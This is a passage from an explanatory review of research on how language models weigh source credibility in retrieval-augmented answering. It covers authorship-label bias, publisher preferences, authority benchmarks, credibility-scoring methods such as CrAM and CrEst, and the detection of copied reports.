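Some labels identify the kind of author instead of the publisher. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, tested whether a model cites different documents when it is told whether a person or a language model wrote them. The experiment tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 500 questions from each of two standard collections. For each question, the model received a list of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and had to answer with citations.

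Llama 3 rewrote some of the documents without adding or removing information. In one version of the test, the document containing the answer was machine-written and the others were human-written. The labels were either all correct or all reversed, so the same document was labeled once as machine-written and once as human-written. In other tests, the document containing the answer was human-written and the others were machine-written.

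All three models were more likely to cite the right document when it was labelled as human-written. For example, when a machine-written document contained the answer, 60% of GPT-4's citations on one set of questions were correct if the document was truthfully labelled as machine-written, and 66% if it was falsely labelled as human-written. For Llama 3, the figures were 45% and 57%. Across all the tests, the difference in citation quality between a human and a machine label was 5 to 18 percentage points. Abolghasemi's summary gives a range of 3 to 18% for the effect of adding authorship information. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports the same bias when the labels gave people's names instead of the word "human".

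The answers hardly changed. In the same example, GPT-4 answered 74.0% of questions correctly with the true labels and 74.2% with the false ones. No model's accuracy on that set of questions differed by more than 3 points between the two. This is partly because only one document contained the answer, so a model that gave it less weight had no other document to use. But the result also shows that a label can change which documents a model cites without changing its answer, so citations are weak evidence of which documents affected an answer.

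The preference for human labels is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that models prefer machine-written passages, because Tan and colleagues didn't tell the models who had written the passages. Machine-written text may fit the question better, as their experiments suggested, while the label "human" gives a document a separate advantage. Abolghasemi sees the preference for human authorship as a competing explanation for the earlier results, but this is hard to accept for passages that had no authorship labels.

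Other researchers have found a similar bias outside RAG. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* describes a study by Germani and Spitale in which most models agreed slightly less with an argument if they were told that another AI had written it. Being told the author's nationality could also change their judgements. In a small additional test, Schuster and colleagues used the labels "User" and "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to choose the assistant's answer and larger ones the user's, while the Gemma models always chose the user's.

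None of this is good provenance-based assessment, because the label "human" doesn't show whether the author was competent or honest, or had access to the facts. The label might be useful evidence if machine-written pages were more often false, but it is as easy to fake as a byline.

### Real publishers

Fictional sources show how a model responds to a type of source, but real publishers also have reputations that a model may have learned in training. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied which news articles models cite on politically sensitive questions, using real articles labelled as left-leaning or right-leaning. They found that the publisher influenced which articles the models cited more than the content did. They warn that a few outlets could disproportionately influence what people read, because users of AI search see only the sources that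 the answer cites. As in Abolghasemi's experiment, though, an effect on citations doesn't establish an effect of the same size on answers.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks such as choosing a product. The agents' decisions showed consistent preferences among news outlets, academic sources and online shops. In some cases the source completely outweighed the content. The preferences varied with the model, the task and how the prompt described the source, and simple instructions often failed to remove them.

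The tasks are different, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of what Chiang and Lee found. Choosing a shop or a newspaper is partly a decision about the source, since a buyer has good reason to care who will deliver the product. The answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who reports it, and two long pages give the model plenty of other material to use. Khan and colleagues don't identify the cause of the preferences or say whether the preferences are desirable.

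### Do models know which websites are authoritative?

A model can favour good sources only if it can tell which ones they are. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this ability in five fairly small models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from the Llama 3 family. In one task, the models scored or ranked websites by authority. The data covered 10,000 web domains, each with a score from 0 to 9 based on PageRank, Google's method of rating pages by the links to them. Another task covered 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, which the researchers scored by how many Wikipedia language editions have an article about them.

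The models matched the benchmark rankings fairly well. A rank correlation of 1 means a model ordered every list exactly as the benchmark did, and 0 means no relationship. The largest model, Qwen3 32B, scored up to 0.75 when ranking websites from their domain names alone. The best scores were about 0.9 for basketball players and films but only 0.53 for songs. When two websites had very different PageRank scores, most models picked the higher one more than 95% of the time.

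Close comparisons were much harder. Given only domain names, the models agreed with PageRank less than half the time in nearly every test. Adding text from the two websites raised agreement to as much as 84%, although text usually made the models worse at ranking longer lists. Yao and colleagues suggest that text distracts a model when it has many sites to compare but gives useful clues when the names are not enough.

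However, PageRank measures how prominent a website is, not how reliable it is. People link to pages because they are useful, entertaining, or widely criticised. A local records office may have few links but be the best source on local records. The benchmark's own averages illustrate the problem:

| Type of website | Average PageRank score | Average score from Qwen3 14B | Average score from Llama 3 8B |
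|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 5.7 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Education | 5.6 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Social media | 6.0 | 8.4 | 6.7 |

According to PageRank, social media sites are slightly more authoritative than government and educational ones. Both models put government first, and the benchmark counts this as a disagreement. The education department of Xinjiang in China has a PageRank score of only 2, while Qwen3 32B gave it a 9. Yao and colleagues accept that the model's score is better here. Some of the PageRank scores are also hard to believe, including a 0 for Spotify.

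The Wikipedia counts are an even weaker measure of reliability. An article in 80 languages shows that a basketball player is famous, but not that he is right about Velmorin, and a song can't be a source for any claim. These results show that models can recognise what is well known, which helps with major institutions but not much with a small hospital or a new research group.

The last part of the benchmark is more informative because it measures whether the answers are correct. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D can prevent heart disease and cancer. They collected ten web pages for each question, deliberately mixing sites with high and low PageRank scores. With all ten pages in the prompt, the five models answered between 51% and 58% of the questions correctly. The models then scored each page's authority from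 its address alone and answered again using only the top three pages. Accuracy rose to between 64% and 75%. When the three pages were chosen by relevance instead, accuracy was only 42% to 58%, so the improvement didn't come simply from having fewer pages to read.

The prompt with all ten pages already included their addresses, so the models had the information they needed to recognise the better sources. They could do so when asked, but didn't make full use of the information while answering. Selecting pages by the models' own scores instead of PageRank also helped, since some of those scores were probably more sensible than the benchmark's.

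The experiment shows how much choosing by authority can help under favourable conditions, because the researchers picked subjects on which little-known sites often publish false claims. With 120 questions, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points in either direction, but all five models improved by at least 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Are sources ignored or outweighed?

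Models do respond to sources. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, changing only the names above the tables changed the answers of all 13 models, usually in favour of institutions. The other material in the prompt can explain the near-zero effects that Chiang and Lee found. Their pages contained about 500 words of argument, and a source preference that decides a tie may be too weak to change an answer when the text favours one side. They also counted complete changes of answer, which can miss small changes in probability.

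But the source has a weak influence compared with other features, including some that are poor evidence. In Gemma 3 4B, naming a government agency instead of a social media user made a difference of 3.4 points before training, and showing the user's table a second time made a difference of 33.2. A date changed GPT-4-turbo's answers about eight times as much as a Wikipedia address did. Impossible statistics from an analyst can also make a model give the analyst more weight, even when other sources disagree.

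It is less certain how far this applies to the best current models. Only Schuster and colleagues tested repetition against source credibility, and their models had to answer immediately. A larger model that reasons first might notice that two passages are identical. One of the largest models in their study responded most strongly to the instruction about repetition, but the even larger Qwen model did not reliably resist repetition with the same instruction, so size alone may not be enough.

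If the weakness persists, a fabricator has little need to imitate a trusted institution. Publishing a false Velmorin result on ten ordinary websites is much easier than publishing it on a government website, and the search step may then give the model several copies.

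## Do methods that score document credibility reduce errors?

Source labels only weakly influence most models, so some developers calculate a credibility score for each document and use it to control how much the document affects the answer. The score can come from a model that reads the text, from the document's agreement with other documents, or from the publisher's record. In many experiments, the researchers supply correct scores because they know which documents are false.

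A system can use the score at several points. Suppose the Velmorin page scores 2 out of 10:

- Filtering: the system discards the page before the model reads it.
- Ranking: the page falls in the search results and may not reach the prompt.
- Prompting: the model reads the page with the score beside it.
- Training: developers have fine-tuned the model on scored documents, so that it relies less on those with low scores.
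- Attention: software reduces the weight that the model's internal calculations give to the page's words.

If the score is wrong, each of these methods suppresses an accurate page as readily as a false one. A good test would therefore include false documents that look credible and true ones from weak sources.

### How CrAM adjusts attention

For credibility-aware generation, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a credibility score next to each document in the prompt and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to take the scores into account. In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected that fine-tuning needs extra computing power and carefully designed training data. Their method, also called CrAM, requires no fine-tuning and changes the model's attention while it answers. CrAM outperformed credibility-aware generation with one, two or three false documents in the prompt.

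As a model processes text, components called attention heads determine how much each word draws on the words before it. CrAM changes some of these heads:

1. It rescales the documents' scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For example, scores of 9, 5 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0.
2. In each chosen head, it multiplies the attention on a document's words by that document's rescaled score. The question itself keeps its full weight.
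3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again.

If a head gave 30% of its attention to each of the three documents and 10% to the question, the documents would end up with 55%, 27% and 0%, and the question with 18%.

To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues gave the model a question with one false document and several true ones, and recorded the probability of the false answer. They then removed each head's attention to the false document in turn and measured how far that probability fell. They ranked the heads by the average drop over 100 questions, and used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to adjust. The selection matters, because adjusting every head in Llama 3 8B cut its accuracy on one set of questions from 36.9% to 22.4%.

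### How much depends on the scores?

Deng and colleagues tested CrAM on two standard collections of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The model received four Wikipedia passages and one false news-style article that GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer. In one version, the true passages had a score of 10 and the false article had a 1. In the other, GPT-3.5 scored all five documents. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

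| Model and questions | True passages only | False article added | CrAM, correct scores given | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores | Low-scoring documents deleted, GPT-3.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B, Natural Questions | 27.6 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 23.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 28.9 | 11.9 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 33.1 | 16.0 | 36.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 |
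| Qwen1.5 7B, TriviaQA | 55.3 | 25.0 | 52.9 | 52.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 62.5 | 28.0 | 59.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 36.8 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 57.7 |

With correct scores, CrAM recovered 19 to 32 percentage points. With GPT-3.5's scores, it kept 88% to 97% of that gain on TriviaQA but only 61% to 70% on Natural Questions. One likely reason is that TriviaQA is easier to answer from memory. Without any documents, the three models answered 28% to 56% of its questions correctly, compared with 7% to 21% for Natural Questions. A scorer that can answer a question from memory can mark down documents that contradict its answer, but it couldn't do this for a drug too new to be in its training data.

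Most of the benefit also comes from having the scores, since deleting the low-scoring documents came within 1.4 to 4.5 points of CrAM. Putting the correct scores in the prompt raised Llama 3's accuracy on Natural Questions from 16.0% to 29.9%, but it barely helped Llama 2 on those questions and made it worse on TriviaQA. Newer models may make better use of such scores.

The test was fairly easy for the method. The true documents were all encyclopedia passages and the false ones all news articles, so GPT-3.5 could have told them apart by genre. Some of the false articles also mentioned the right answer in order to deny it, for example by saying that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Deng and colleagues think this is why CrAM sometimes did better than the model did with true passages alone.

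No true document came from a weak source, so the results don't measure how often CrAM would suppress such a document. The rescaling step makes this a concern. If three good pages about Velmorin score 9, 9 and 8, the third gets a weight of 0 in the adjusted heads, just as it would if it had scored 1.

A more recent method, *ReliableRAG* (2026), selects chains of reasoning instead of whole documents, but its test has much the same design. A language model wrote three false documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer, and the credibility scores were either fixed at 10 and 1 or generated by another model.

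### Scoring documents by agreement

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores retrieved documents solely by how similar they are to one another, so it doesn't need a knowledgeable scorer. It converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assumes that an unseen true document lies close to most of the retrieved ones. A document's score is 1 divided by its estimated squared distance from this true document.

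CrEst can estimate that distance from any three documents. If AB is the squared distance between documents A and B, and so on, then A's squared distance from the truth is

½(AB + AC − BC).

This works only if the documents' errors are unrelated, a condition similar to the conditional independence in the argument about witnesses. Suppose A is an accurate page about Velmorin, and B and C are near-copies of one fabrication. The squared distance is 1 between the copies and 5 between A and each copy. A's estimated distance from the truth is then ½(5 + 5 − 1) = 4.5, which gives it a credibility score of 0.22. Each copy's estimated distance is ½(5 + 1 − 5) = 0.5, which gives it a score of 2, nine times that of the accurate page.

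Adila and colleagues acknowledge that false documents can get high scores when they are in the majority. They consider this rare, citing a 2016 study of retrieval systems. It may be rare for ordinary questions, but false documents could more easily be the majority for narrow claims on which reliable sites have published nothing, like those that led chatbots to the Pravda network.

CrEst uses the scores either to scale the model's attention or to label the documents in the prompt. In the labelling version, it prompts the model several times with scores from different embedding programs and picks the answer most similar to the rest.

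Adila and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 26.86% but don't specify the comparison. The closest match in their results is on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, where Mistral Nemo scored 26.87 points higher with CrEst and InstructRAG together than with ordinary retrieval. InstructRAG, which has the model first reason about each document's relevance, accounts for 19.2 of those points alone. By itself, the labelling version of CrEst improved the two Mistral models by 1.8 to 10.8 points on four sets of short-answer questions. Results for Gemma 7B ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 31.

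These tests mostly measured whether CrEst could favour documents that contained the answer over those that didn't, which is closer to relevance than to credibility. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a similar word in 20% to 80% of the documents. CrEst held up better than InstructRAG, but its performance fell as the corrupted documents became harder to distinguish from the accurate ones. Swapping a word is a much milder attack than writing several pages that argue for the same false answer.

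### Using a publisher's record

A publisher's track record is harder to fake than agreement among sources. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (IJCAI 2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues tested whether knowing this record helps models check claims. They collected 611 claims that fact-checkers had already judged, 125 true and 486 false. For each claim, Google had returned at least one page that GPT-4 classified as supporting it and one that GPT-4 classified as contradicting it. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of the claims.

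The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the accuracy and bias of news outlets. The researchers marked the rating as missing if the website didn't cover a publisher. They tried removing pages from publishers with low ratings, adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score when ranking passages, and describing the publisher beside each passage in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on all 611 claims when the models answered directly.

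| Model | No publisher information | Filtering | Ranking | Description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 71.4% | 71.5% | 67.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Mistral | 77.6% | 77.7% | 75.1% | 79.9% |

Describing the publisher raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 2.3 points. LLaMA 3.1 had the largest gain, 4.9 points on the claims with a confirmed conflict, when another model had written descriptions of the unrated publishers. With expert ratings alone, it gained 2.8 points on those claims. When the models reasoned before answering, the expert ratings changed accuracy on all 611 claims by −0.5 to +1.5 points.

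Ge and colleagues write that LLaMA 3.1 improved by 10 points on F1, which here gives true and false claims equal weight. In their results, comparisons that use the same prompt show a gain of at most about 3 points. F1 is a better measure than accuracy for this collection because a program that always answered "false" would be right on 79.5% of the claims.

Ranking by credibility made every model less accurate. Ge and colleagues explain that a trustworthy publisher's page may not contain the evidence needed to judge the claim. They also warn that filtering can remove useful counter-evidence, although they didn't count how many accurate pages it removed. Choosing pages by authority helped in Yao and colleagues' experiment, but they had picked subjects where it was likely to help.

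The false pages in the IJCAI study came from the web, so this test is more realistic than one with generated articles. The study also shows that credibility ratings are hard to produce. Of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as unreliable, the annotators had judged about 70% to be trustworthy. Four researchers who checked some of the claims themselves did hardly better with the expert ratings (50.3%) than without them (49.5%).

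Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, got a much larger effect by multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a fixed value for its type of source. On 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents in the top five results from 48% to 72%. But they measured the search results and not the answers, and the metadata in their collection identified the weak sources.

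Multiplying similarity by credibility can also rank a true claim too low. Suppose blogs have a credibility value of 0.5 and government sites a value of 1. A nurse's accurate blog post about a side effect of Velmorin, with a similarity of 0.9, would score 0.45. It would rank below a general government page on heart drugs with a similarity of 0.6, which would score 0.6.

All of these methods assume that the publisher's name is genuine. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing authenticates the claim. Cryptographic signatures could confirm the name, but few web pages have them.

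### Asking the model to rate trustworthiness first

If no rating is available, a developer can ask the model for one. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. The paper's main method breaks an answer into separate claims, checks each one against every retrieved document, and shows the model where the documents disagree before it answers again. This method raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 82.60% to 85.03%.

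When the model also rated the documents' trustworthiness before answering again, accuracy reached 85.19%. The gain of 0.16 points is about one more correct answer per 600 questions, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues call the gain modest and present the experiment as preliminary. They don't report whether the ratings were accurate, so it is unclear whether the model rated the documents badly or rated them well but made little use of the ratings.

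A good rating would need to prevent the error in one of their examples. A model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After learning that the documents disagreed, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing gum was illegal.

### Tracing reports to a common origin

Methods from late 2026 check whether documents share an origin, which text scores and publisher ratings do not reveal. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. All had passed an automatic correctness check, but 33.2% supported their main claim with several web pages that came from the same original source.

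Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to assess answers in stages, which include checking whether the cited pages have at least two independent origins and whether the answer handles disagreement properly. They then used its assessments to train another model, Qwen3 8B, to write answers from a fixed set of documents. The share of answers that passed the independence check rose from 31% to 62%, according to a separate judge. This measures how well an answer uses its citations, and they state that it doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

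Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how copies of a claim affect whether models believe it. They presented false claims about invented people as reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how often models accepted the claims, including when a note stated that all the reports were reprints of one story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
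|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that used the note correctly would treat three copies like one report. The note hardly changed the two smaller models' responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones that it would often have accepted from a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, much as a checklist made some models distrust valid statistics.

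Metales and colleagues got better results by removing copies before the model saw them. Their software groups articles that share many five-word sequences and passes on only the earliest article in each group. They tested this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. When phi4 saw every report, it accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With one report per group, it accepted 9% of the copied false claims, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. Unlike fine-tuning against repetition, removing copies requires no change to the model.

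Removing copies helps little when a model accepts the first report it reads. In a simulated news stream, it reduced the share of copied false claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted from 75% to 65%. Requiring two separate groups of reports before accepting a claim is also a poor substitute for a judge. In the same simulation, this rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims, because the software often missed at least one of ten copies and counted it as a separate group. The rule also rejected half of the true claims, because they had only one original source.

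The text comparison linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test that measures what share of the names, figures and quotations in a later article are missing from the earlier one. They call this share the article's novelty, and count the article as a copy if it is below 0.4. If a second Velmorin page contains ten such items and eight are in the first page, its novelty is 0.2, so it counts as a copy.

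This caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded, and 74% when phi4 also added invented details to disguise the copying. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it found only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with another, because journalists who rework a press release usually add names and figures. Twenty websites that had each rewritten the Velmorin press release could therefore still look like many independent sources.

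Reports with a common origin can also contain some separate evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then k sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three journalists at the same Velmorin press conference will all repeat a mistake in the trial, but each could mishear a different figure. If ρ is 0.5, their reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, so counting them as three gives them too much weight and counting them as one gives them too little.

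None of these methods detects sources that agree on a false claim without copying each other. Metales and colleagues describe this as an open problem. If two clinics that sell Velmorin arranged to publish the same invented figure, each in its own words and with its own patients' stories, software that compares the pages would count them as two independent reports.
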